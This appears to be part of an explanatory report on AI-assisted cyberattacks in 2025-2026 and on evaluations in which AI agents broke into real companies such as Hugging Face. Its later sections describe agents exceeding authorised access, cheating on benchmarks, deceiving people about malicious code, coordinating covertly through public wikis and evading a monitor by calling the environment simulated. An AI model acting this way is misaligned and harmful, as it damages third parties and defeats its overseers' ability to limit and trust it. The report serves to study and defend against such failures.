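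In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November, suspected Chinese state hackers tried to get into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). They had connected ordinary open-source security programs, such as scanners and password crackers, to Claude Code through MCP servers. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for instance to approve breaking into a system after the agent had examined it, or to decide which data to take.

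According to a summary by the security company Bricklayer, the agent also sometimes made up passwords and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. ARTEMIS had a similar weakness in its university trial. False reports waste a customer's time, but an attacker can discard them and move on to the next target, so an agent too unreliable to sell as a penetration tester may still be useful to a criminal.

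Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations (Security Today, *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign*, 2025).

### The dispute over "80 to 90%"

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get such reliable work from models that frustrate everybody else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the internet addresses involved, so outsiders could not check their own records for it.

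The estimate also depends on the unit of work. If an agent runs 995 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done 99.5% of the steps, but its share might be 85% if work is measured in the hours a human team would have needed. One of the five decisions may have been which ministry to attack, and counting it as a single step would understate its importance. Anthropic could also see only the work that passed through Claude, so its estimate would omit anything the operators did by hand or with another company's model.

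Later evidence makes the attack more believable but doesn't confirm the percentage. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released around the time of the campaign, succeeded on a minority of simulated networks using only standard tools. That fits a campaign that tried about 30 targets and got into a few. By late 2026, AISI had watched stronger models take over a much harder network in every completed run, and other organisations had described real attacks that needed little human direction. These results involve newer models and different attackers, so they don't show how the people and the agent divided the work in 2025.

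Anthropic has since dealt with one of the complaints. Its next large set of cases, published in September 2026, listed addresses and domains the attackers had used, so other security teams can search for them.

### Measuring uplift without a comparison

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also tries to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth.

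In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an activist working alone targeted 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers. Anthropic's examples of depth include spies who stole the software of a drone's vision system and spent several days reconstructing its design, including its suppliers and an unannounced product.

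Uplift is the harm done with AI minus the harm that would have happened without it, and investigators can observe only the first. Researchers can't run an ablation on a real crime by repeating it without Claude, so Anthropic relies on its judgement that, a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. That judgement may well be right, but it doesn't give a number to compare with the gains on a cyber range.

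The table sets out Anthropic's five main groups of cyber cases.

| Operator | What the agents did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran deceptive email campaigns, maintained the attack software, sorted stolen data | Chose each target, adjusted the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
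| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Searched for exposed credentials, explored systems, copied data | Set general goals, demanded money | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, over a terabyte from another firm |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Looked for unknown flaws, surveyed networks, collected documents on a schedule | Built the system, used its output, took part in break-ins | About 50 targets, at least three of them breached |
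| Russian-speaking extortionists | Tested many websites in parallel | Set the list of targets, demanded money | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, no access to the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| One French-speaking activist | Wrote attack software, explored systems, reviewed code | Chose political targets, published private data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The ShinyHunters affiliates supervised their agents the least. In one operation, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep people signed in to an account, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work. The Russian spies kept a person in charge of choosing targets, but the harm they did was at least as serious. Anthropic also distinguishes autonomy from harm, noting that a person directed every step in several of the worst break-ins.

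Across the groups, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack, what to do with the results and how to make money from them. Agents may be able to make those choices too, but the operators had reasons to keep them, since spies have to follow orders and extortionists want to be paid. The division of labour therefore reflects what the operators wanted as well as what the agents could do, as it did in the trials with human testers.

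Anthropic chose these cases because they were its most notable and novel, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. They also involve only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber attacks run on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The cases therefore probably understate what an attacker with unrestricted access to those models could do.

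### Google's warnings through 2026

Google's descriptions of the threat grew more alarming over the year. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by the company's threat intelligence group, credited AI with "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. It had found criminals with an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). A North Korean military group had used AI to test thousands of exploits, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). In both cases, AI helped people prepare attacks rather than run them.

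In the main case in Google's September report, an attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions into a team of agents. The agents scanned for weak systems, solved technical problems without an operator and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker supplied the goal and the instructions, and apparently carried out the original break-in without the agents, since they were set up afterwards.

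SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the attacker as the criminal group TeamPCP and includes planning and building the system in the six hours. It also lists several state-backed groups, most of which used AI as an assistant, for example to translate deceptive messages or find email addresses. One Chinese group was building an automated attack system, which Google described as an experiment. In September, there was therefore much less evidence of agents running whole operations than of attackers using AI.

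In mid-November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Mancini (2026), in *Google*, explains that the company had raised its assessment to "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. An attack in which a person picks every victim could therefore still belong to Stage 5. Google also described systems that work out which flaw a software update fixed and build an attack on it without human involvement. Both descriptions can be true because one part of an attack can run unattended while a person controls the rest.

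In May, Help Net Security quoted John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, calling some malware "mostly experimental". Hultquist was describing malicious programs that consult a model after they reach a victim's device. The agents in Google's later reports work from outside and use many tools, so the November announcement concerns a different kind of attack and does not reverse the May remark.

### Toolkits that anyone can download

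In 2025, models needed the Incalmo toolkit to attack a large test network. By October 2026, attackers were using free toolkits that do much of the same organising work. Developers publish the toolkits as penetration-testing software, but the software cannot verify whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

TrendAI, the enterprise security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro, found the toolkit CyberStrikeAI on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the toolkit divided the attack among 44 agents, whose jobs ranged from finding weak systems to copying data and writing reports. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. The server held reports, all in the same format, on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan.

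The count of 44 agents is a poor measure of how capable the system was, because many agents can be copies of one model with different instructions. TrendAI says the 19 organisations were subject to "validation activity", in which the toolkit checks whether suspected weaknesses are real. It doesn't say that the attacker breached them all, and it doesn't know which models the attacker used.

TrendAI's two other cases from Japan involved more human work. In one, a person led a 24-day campaign with help from a language model. The attacker stole land and business records, Windows passwords and email data from a server that still had its default login details. In the other, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns in ten months and used AI only to write tools and scripts. Agents ran the attack in one of the three cases, although investigators had looked for AI in all of them.

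The security company Check Point studied criminals' copies of another toolkit, ARTEX. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign, ARTEX's agents produced over 400,000 messages about 292 targets with no further instructions after the attacker set them up. The messages include failed attempts and notes between agents, so the total measures activity, not successful break-ins. Google's investigators had also found such toolkits in real intrusions, according to *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026).

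In a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, one hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, according to a Reuters report retold in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, for about $5,000 in model fees. The hacker used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and did no further work after starting the agents.

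### What the toolkits change

Skill is the hardest of the changes to measure. A toolkit contains decisions that an experienced person has already made, such as which program to run first and what to do with its results, so its user needs less knowledge. Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." But many of the attackers in the published cases had relevant skills. The two students in the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic described attended a school of computer engineering, and one had worked at a security company. The Russian spies presumably had professional training. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that skilled people can do the work of a team than that complete beginners can become dangerous.

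The number of simultaneous targets has changed more obviously. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a suspected state group targeted about 30 organisations. In September 2026, a single hacker began an attack on more than 1,200 websites. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because breaking into a ministry can take far more work than breaking into a website, and a state group may care about one particular ministry. But an attacker who will take any victim benefits greatly from working on many at once.

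Toolkits can also reduce the number of human decisions per target. In 2025, people were already making only four to six decisions per campaign, a small share of the actions. In the ARTEX campaign, one set-up covered 292 targets. The attackers still checked on progress, so they kept control without approving each step. Ordinary Claude Code users make the same change as they gain experience, moving from approving each step to interrupting the agent.

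The reported speed of an attack depends on which stages are timed. The three hours in Anthropic's fastest case began after the attacker had a stolen credential, and it is unclear whether Google's six hours included the first break-in. In July 2026, agents took about four days to map 21 connected government systems in Taiwan, compromise 85 accounts and copy more than 2,564 personnel records, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. An attacker may also go slowly to avoid notice, so the length of a campaign doesn't show how fast an agent can work.

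Together, these changes make poorer victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack on one target costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns V when it succeeds. It is profitable on average if V is greater than c/p. The campaign that Forlini describes cost $5,000 for 1,200 websites, or about $4.17 per target, and succeeded against 100 of them, or about 1 in 12. The attackers therefore needed to earn about $50 per victim to break even.

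If a person at $60 an hour had spent ten hours on each website with the same success rate, the break-even value would have been $7,200. A small shop whose data would sell for $500 wouldn't be worth that person's time, but $500 is ten times the agents' break-even value of $50. The $50 leaves out the hacker's own time, equipment and risk of arrest, so the real threshold is higher, though it could rise a good deal and still be far below $7,200.

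Removing the toolkits from public websites wouldn't make attacks as hard as they used to be for every attacker. Trend Micro describes two campaigns against government organisations and other targets in Latin America in which agents wrote many of their own tools during the attack. The OpenSage agent did the same on its test tasks.

### From the cases to the headlines

Fortune introduced Forlini's article with the idea that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters". The phrase fits the ARTEX users, who checked on their agents from time to time, better than the hacker in the article, who reportedly did nothing after starting the agents. It fits the Russian spies least, since they chose every target. It also leaves out that somebody has to acquire the tools before the agents run and sell the stolen data afterwards.

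Some of the strongest statements are openly inferences. The headline of Woollacott (2026), *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, is an assumption by Google's researchers about attackers they mostly haven't observed. The Signal reported that after Google found criminals with an AI-assisted exploit in May, Hultquist reasoned that well-funded states were probably doing the same. This is a sensible guess, since states have more money and experts than most criminals, but it adds no new case to the evidence. When Axios ran the headline "The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools" in November 2026, the cases already supported the rise, but how frightened a particular organisation should be depends on how well it has protected itself.

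Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common. Cases since 2025 suggest the same, but nobody has published a count of all attacks, so the share run by agents can't be calculated. Reports could also be increasing because investigators have learned what to look for. Some of the incidents in the news weren't crimes by an operator. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone having ordered it.

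### Who finds the cases

The reports published so far cover only attacks that somebody noticed. They leave out any attack in which an agent copied a database without leaving a trace, which makes agents look less capable than they are. They also leave out failed attacks that nobody investigated, so agents look more reliable than they are.

AI developers can read what attackers ask their models to do, so they see the planning in detail. They cannot follow an attacker who switches to a competitor's model, and no developer can see what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private machine. According to Mousicos, criminals increasingly choose cheap Chinese models. Anthropic's cases therefore include only attackers who used Claude and were caught.

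Security companies have a wider view, because they investigate breaches whichever model the attacker used. Google's September findings drew on breach investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, its tracking of known attackers and activity on its own platforms, according to CyberInsider. TrendAI worked from servers that attackers had left open to the internet. The logs and lists of targets it found there are unusually direct evidence, but more careful attackers may use agents differently.

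These companies also gain from alarm. Google presented its November warning in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a product called AI Threat Defense. Anthropic doesn't sell the same kind of protection, but a report that its model can do a spy agency's work also advertises the model. This doesn't make the cases false, but it gives readers a reason to rely more on figures such as the number of accounts compromised than on names for a new era.

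Attackers can exaggerate as well. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42 investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack, in which criminals break into a network and demand payment. It compares the attack's impact to about two weeks of work by several human teams. Part of the evidence for the agents' role is what the attacker, who had a reason to seem unstoppable, told the investigators during ransom negotiations.

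The attack on Taiwan has better support, because the country's digital ministry confirmed that it was nearly autonomous. A ministry has more to lose than a vendor does by publicly admitting a breach of government systems. It still has some interest in how people understand the attack, since a breach by an advanced AI may be less embarrassing than one through a stolen password. The reports about ARTEX also support each other, because Google and Check Point both describe attackers using it.

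### Unlocked doors

The published evidence suggests that most intruders still get in as they did before agents, through stolen passwords, deceptive messages, badly configured systems or flaws for which an update already exists. Anthropic found that none of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique. Hultquist, quoted by Mancini, similarly said that the attacks exploit problems nobody has fixed "with much greater speed and scale." TrendAI compared agents to a larger workforce whose work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors."

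Criminals also automated this work long before they had language models. Google's September report, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, calls scripts a longtime staple of such operations. Better organisation can speed up attacks too, so speed alone is not evidence of AI use. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's finding that the typical time between one criminal group's break-in and its handover to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because groups that sell access began preparing the handover in advance.

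There are exceptions. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report used agents to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented flaw against at least four websites. No updates existed for these flaws. If models keep getting better at finding such flaws, the share of breaches that ordinary maintenance would have prevented may fall.

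Agents still make many mistakes, and the experts Mousicos cites think good basic security is enough to keep companies safe for now. That advice is sound, but agents leave companies less time to follow it. Suppose a company takes three weeks to install an important update and is one of 1,200 equally attractive targets. An attacker who can examine 20 targets a month by hand will get to about 15 in that time, so the company has roughly a 1% chance of being examined before it installs the update. Agents that can examine all 1,200 in three weeks will almost certainly reach it before then, possibly on the first day.

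## Security tests and training runs in which agents reached real systems

The criminals and spies behind these campaigns wanted their agents to break in. During 2026, agents also got into companies that nobody had picked as targets, while AI developers and outside testers were training or testing the models. The testers intended to limit what the agents could reach or do, but the actual limits were often different.

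OpenAI had seen a harmless version of this problem two years earlier. Its September 2024 system card for o1 describes a capture-the-flag task in which the target machine failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a management service that the testers had left reachable by mistake, and used it to start the target and obtain the hidden text. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but noted that the model had responded to an impossible task by acquiring extra resources. In 2026, agents again faced tasks they couldn't solve as set, but some of them could reach the public internet.

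The table compares the main cases. Irregular is an outside company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers.

| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Outcome | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | Open internet, for downloading tools | Open internet | 19 actions outside the test's scope, no known harm | AISI's security team, on the fourth day |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests, from January | No internet | Open internet | Intrusions at three organisations, and a fourth case found later | Anthropic, searching old records |
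| OpenAI, Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | No internet | Open internet | One website exploited (OpenAI), one company breached (Meta), three companies breached (Google) | Irregular says it told the developers in late July |
| OpenAI's own security tests, July | Software packages, no direct internet | Open internet | Parts of Hugging Face compromised | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring |
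| OpenAI's web research tasks, May to July | Reading the web | Reading and posting | About 18,000 posts on public sites | The main site's moderators, later outside researchers |

### A connection meant for downloads

AISI's case was the only one in which the agents had the access their testers intended. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was using 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It isolated them from its other systems but didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

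In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) summarises in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, and denied that the code was malicious when someone publicly warned that it was. The project's maintainer refused the code. A suspicious outsider ran it, but in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

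AISI found no real-world harm. It thinks several cases came close to harm, because cautious people rather than a technical barrier had stopped the agent. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. The alert came from its general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran.

AISI gave the agents an open internet connection so they could download tools, but the same connection also allowed them to message strangers. Limiting it to the sites that supply the tools would have kept most of the benefit. AISI says it uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

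### Tests that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations in all.

The six runs were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the models had to find hidden text in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the text. The models mostly got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, so these intrusions are weak evidence of how well the models can attack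 a well-defended company.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, the model also deleted a user's account in one run.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

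None of these victims had contacted Anthropic, and the first two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a case its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system in January and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Other developers had used the same tests. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the site, so both companies may have counted the same one.

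*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 breached one company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach and promised a full account once it had all the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Irregular's spokesperson said that the fault Anthropic had already disclosed caused the breach and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (Shepparton News).

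Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in a public code collection in the other two. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July but saw no need to make them public. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

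*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as a single issue and says it told the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says it notified Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts could be right if Irregular then warned its other customers. Because the headlines were spread over seven weeks, one faulty test environment looked like a series of separate failures. But the shared fault let at least six models from four companies break into real systems, so the behaviour isn't limited to one developer.

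### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environment could give an agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, depending on the task. It provided no direct internet access for ExploitGym, the security benchmark in use during the incident, according to an update to the company's first disclosure (OpenAI (2026)). Starting on 8 July, agents got past the network limits and reached the public internet.

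Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 server processes, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some of the agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's internal network.

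Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day.

A team inside OpenAI had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning traffic, and staff traced it to a security evaluation but advised that the run didn't need to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. Security tests normally involve scanning, so an alert about it is easy to dismiss, but the traffic's destination should have stood out.

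### "Read-only" access to the web

A different group of OpenAI's agents did have permission to use the web (Fortune, 2026). They were working on timed research tasks in an environment that was supposed to let them read pages but not write anything, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). But they left roughly 18,000 posts on public sites between May and July.

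About 17,000 of the posts were on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names there. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reconstructed the posts from the site's history. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had shared tips on cheating in their tasks and hiding what they were doing. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

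The full extent is unknown. In September, investigators interviewed for Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites; one counted 18 and another 23. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher set up in 2008. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found unauthorised edits on its sites. The two Reuters reporters describe the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, which seems fair, although DSEwiki's operator spent hours cleaning up.

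NIST's scheme classes research on the open web as read-only, and an inventory of these agents' tools would probably have listed them as read-only too. The posts show that "read-only" describes the developer's intent. It becomes a guarantee only if software outside the model enforces it and someone has checked that the enforcement works on sites the developer doesn't control. Nobody can check all of those sites, because there are millions of them and many are old and poorly maintained.

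A developer can be more confident about a read-only connection to one database, because its own staff can set the permissions and test whether they can be bypassed. This is true of the garden centre's stock query but not of its web search, although both tools would be labelled read-only. It is therefore safer to assume that an agent meant only to read the open web might occasionally write to it.

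### Two rates that measure different things

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July figures were six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but this ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the tests were relative to each other.

The numerators cover different events. AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count would be close to zero, since the most serious attempts it recorded failed. Anthropic's count would presumably rise if it included every failed attempt to contact an outside system.

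The denominators also differ. Every agent in AISI's exercise had the open internet. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which it believed Claude could have obtained access, and in many of them the model may never have had a working connection or a reason to look for one. If Anthropic divided the seven runs it now knows of by the 481 million records in its wider search, the rate would fall to about 0.0000015% without any change in the agents' behaviour.

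AISI's overall rate also depends on which models it tested, because their individual rates differed widely. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The ten out-of-scope runs were also not independent, because one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used.

Both searches may have missed cases. Reports since then have added more, including an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. In October, it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to do something similar in ordinary use, because users seldom tell an agent to break into a computer and the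 developers' usual safeguards would be running.

### Faulty set-up, false belief or persistence

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the match between what a model does and what people want from it. Irregular and Meta also blamed the test's configuration. This explanation has considerable merit. Without the open connection, none of the models in Irregular's tests could have attacked a real company, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

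A configuration error explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why some models attacked when others in the same position held back. Anthropic tested this by replaying its incidents from the moments just before the harmful actions. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined every time. Because the set-up was the same, the difference must come from the models. They can't be simply ranked, however, because Opus 5 almost always went ahead in a replay of the research model's incident.

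A more sympathetic explanation is that the models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation. Their testers had told them that everything was simulated, and simulated networks often look realistic. Mythos 5 said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the internet it was using wasn't real.

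In its later analysis, Anthropic regrets relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said it saw such signs after about one in every 100 actions.

The researchers then edited the record to strengthen the evidence that the target was real. At one point in the run, this raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when told plainly that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. The false belief therefore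 seems to have been partly an excuse for continuing. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and considers it, along with what it calls recklessness, a form of misalignment.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but held a different false belief, that the company had agreed to take part. The researchers tested this by adding one piece of information at a time before the model acted.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
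|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading. A human penetration tester would have made sure they had permission before starting, but Opus 4.7 hardly ever brought it up. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model always acknowledged that nobody had.

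OpenAI emphasises the remaining explanation, persistence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names four causes, all of which it treats as misalignment: cheating to earn a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages during the incident.

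Most of those agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a solver reached the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so continuing the attack could not have improved their scores.

Most of the other well-documented cases also involved unsolvable tasks. The research model had lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. Opus 4.7 attacked the intended system for about 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But unsolvable tasks can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had what it needed.

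Agents also persist partly because of how the task is set up. When Anthropic's researchers gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up on its own, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it tried seven more times to stop. Agents that carry on for days because no one has given them a way to stop are still a danger to other people.

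Some of the persistence came from training. OpenAI found that probing of test infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training reinforced this behavior. Anthropic left some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked out of Mythos 5's final training. It suspected they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version with more such exercises averaged 2.8 and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

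The three explanations are therefore more compatible than the public dispute suggests. Faulty set-ups let agents reach real companies' systems and sometimes left them with nothing they were permitted to do, while the models' training influenced whether they attacked. Most of the evidence about the models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's replays also start partway through a run, so they may exaggerate how often a model would behave this way from a fresh start. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Nolan reports criticism of the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, which covered only about a week of activity and whose three investigators had a few days at OpenAI's offices.

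Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki, told Reuters that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind it" and not with the machine. His view is compatible with all three explanations, because a developer that trains a persistent model and gives it a faulty sandbox is responsible for both.

### Which models stopped

Google says that Gemini ended each of its three intrusions when it found that it had accessed a real company. If so, it behaved better than Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, though only after it had gained access. Three cases are limited evidence, because a model that stopped only 30% of the time would still have about a 1 in 37 chance of stopping in all three. Google also hasn't published records that would let outsiders check its account.

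Anthropic's research model also stopped after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's later replays, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which suggests the original stop was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never have stopped.

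Reminders about scope also lost their effect quickly. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found a similar effect in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule given at the start of a thousand-action run may therefore have little effect by the end.

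Other agents can also make a model less hesitant. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, but not well enough to rely on. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after concluding that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

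### Safeguards that the testers had switched off

In the AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI security tests, the models ran without some or all of the protections that come with public versions. AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful security requests. Testers do this to find out the most a model can do, and AISI says the practice has been common.

Anthropic later ran its filters on the records of its three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three. But the instructions alone triggered them, before the models had done anything, because the task was to attack a computer. The filters would have ended a properly isolated test just as quickly, so testers can't simply leave them on.

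The filter in Claude Code's auto mode evaluates individual actions instead. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which would probably have prevented most of the harm. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that model's attack closely resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews an agent's records after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

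## Attacks on agents through the material their tools read

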